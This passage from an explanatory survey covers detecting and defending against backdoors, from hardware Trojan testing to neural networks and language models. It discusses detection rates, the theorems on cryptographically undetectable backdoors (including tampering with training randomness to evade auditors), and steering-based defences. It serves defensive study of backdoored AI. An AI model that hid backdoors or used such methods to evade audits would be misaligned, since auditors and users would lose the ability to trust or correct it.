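The tester doesn't know which signals form the trigger, but repeated excitation makes the right combination more likely. In the example with four signals at 10% each, the other three have a 0.1³ = 0.001 chance of matching whenever the first does. The probability that all four coincide at least once in N such patterns is

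1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

which is about 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. Random testing would need about 10,000 patterns to excite the first signal 1,000 times. MERO needs fewer because each pattern excites many rare signals at once. On standard benchmark circuits, its test sets were about 85% shorter on average than random ones, with similar or better detection of Trojans.

MERO is less effective against triggers that combine many signals, because each added signal makes a match less likely. The Trojan's effect must also reach an output for the test to detect it.

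A tester could apply the same idea to Llama-3.1-8B by strongly activating each of its 458,752 MLP neurons 1,000 times. If each text strongly activated 1,000 neurons that still needed it, about 459,000 texts would be enough, a manageable number. But the trigger might depend on a combination of common activations rather than on a rare neuron. The tester would also have no trusted output for most of the texts. A tester with a clean base model could look for texts on which its output differs unexpectedly from the audited model's, but fine-tuning would also cause many harmless differences.

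Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2019, is a closer counterpart to MERO for image classifiers. It sets one neuron at a time to a range of activations and records the score of each class. If a neuron can push the answer to one class whatever the image shows, ABS treats the neuron as suspect and searches for an input pattern with the same effect. ABS needs no correct reference copy, because no single neuron should be able to override every image. Liu and colleagues tested it on 177 backdoored and 144 clean classifiers, and it detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings with only one sample image per class.

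ABS works best when a backdoor depends on one or a few neurons and always produces the same class. A backdoor in a language model can produce any text, and it may depend on a group of neurons that compensate for one another, like the six neurons for the word after "an".

Backdoor detectors for language models can work without a reference copy if the backdoor leaves a recognisable structure. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, studied models in which someone had rewritten fewer than ten neurons. Without a clean copy to compare against, detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the altered test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

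At those rates, the share of flagged models that are really altered depends on how common backdoors are. If half of all models had one, about 90% of the flagged models would be altered. If one model in 1,000 had one, a scan of 100,000 models would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 9,690, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be altered. An auditor could then reasonably use the detectors to choose models for closer inspection, but not to reject them. The rates also apply to only one kind of edit, and a backdoor spread over many weights may not leave the same structure.

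### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A better detector can't solve the problem in every case. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D accepts the honest model] − Pr[D accepts the backdoored model]| ≤ ε(n)

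where n is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other fixed power as n grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

They proved this for two kinds of access:

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
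| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain lattice problems |

The result for inputs and outputs holds even if the auditor can also query the original, honest model. No efficient search can find an input on which the audited model and the original differ. A correct reference copy therefore doesn't help an auditor who can compare only outputs, and neither does any test-pattern generator. An auditor who can read both models' weights can still compare them directly.

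In the networks covered by the second result, training leaves the hidden layer's random weights fixed and adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training method exactly and tampers only with the choice of random numbers, so a record of the data and the procedure doesn't expose the backdoor. An auditor who supplied the random numbers could rule out this kind of tampering.

The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, not that most backdoors are undetectable. The second result doesn't cover ordinary transformers. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues used stronger cryptographic assumptions to extend the idea to deeper networks that their owner has obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that the weights reveal nothing beyond what the network computes. An auditor could reasonably refuse to certify an obfuscated model.

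*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defence against backdoors is possible. In its setting, the trigger is drawn at random rather than chosen by the attacker. The defender sees the model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For general circuits of realistic size, it proves that no efficient defence exists if a strong form of obfuscation is possible. Large neural networks are closer to the general case, so the positive result gives little assurance that they can be defended efficiently.

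*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and three other researchers, responds to the 2022 theorem by showing that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Suppose the user knows that the right answer is a linear function of the input, such as f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂, but doesn't know the coefficients 3 and 2. To get the answer for (4, 1), the user picks a random point such as (−7, 5), adds it to the input to get (−3, 6), and runs the model on (−7, 5) and (−3, 6). The outputs are −11 and 3, and subtracting the first from the second gives 14, which is f(4, 1). The model never receives (4, 1), so a trigger there has no effect, and random points are unlikely to hit another trigger.

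Like metamorphic testing, this defence relies on a relation between outputs, but it uses that relation to correct an answer instead of checking one. It requires the right answers to follow a simple mathematical structure, at least approximately, and nobody knows of such a structure for open-ended language tasks.

Harabor and colleagues tried a practical alternative on 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion weights. They steered the models' activations along a direction derived from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to detect backdoored models. Steering this way switched the backdoors off no better than steering along random directions, and no single setting worked across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs this defence wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice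 tests can miss damage to a steered model's written answers, so anyone who tries to remove a backdoor this way should also check the model's ordinary writing.
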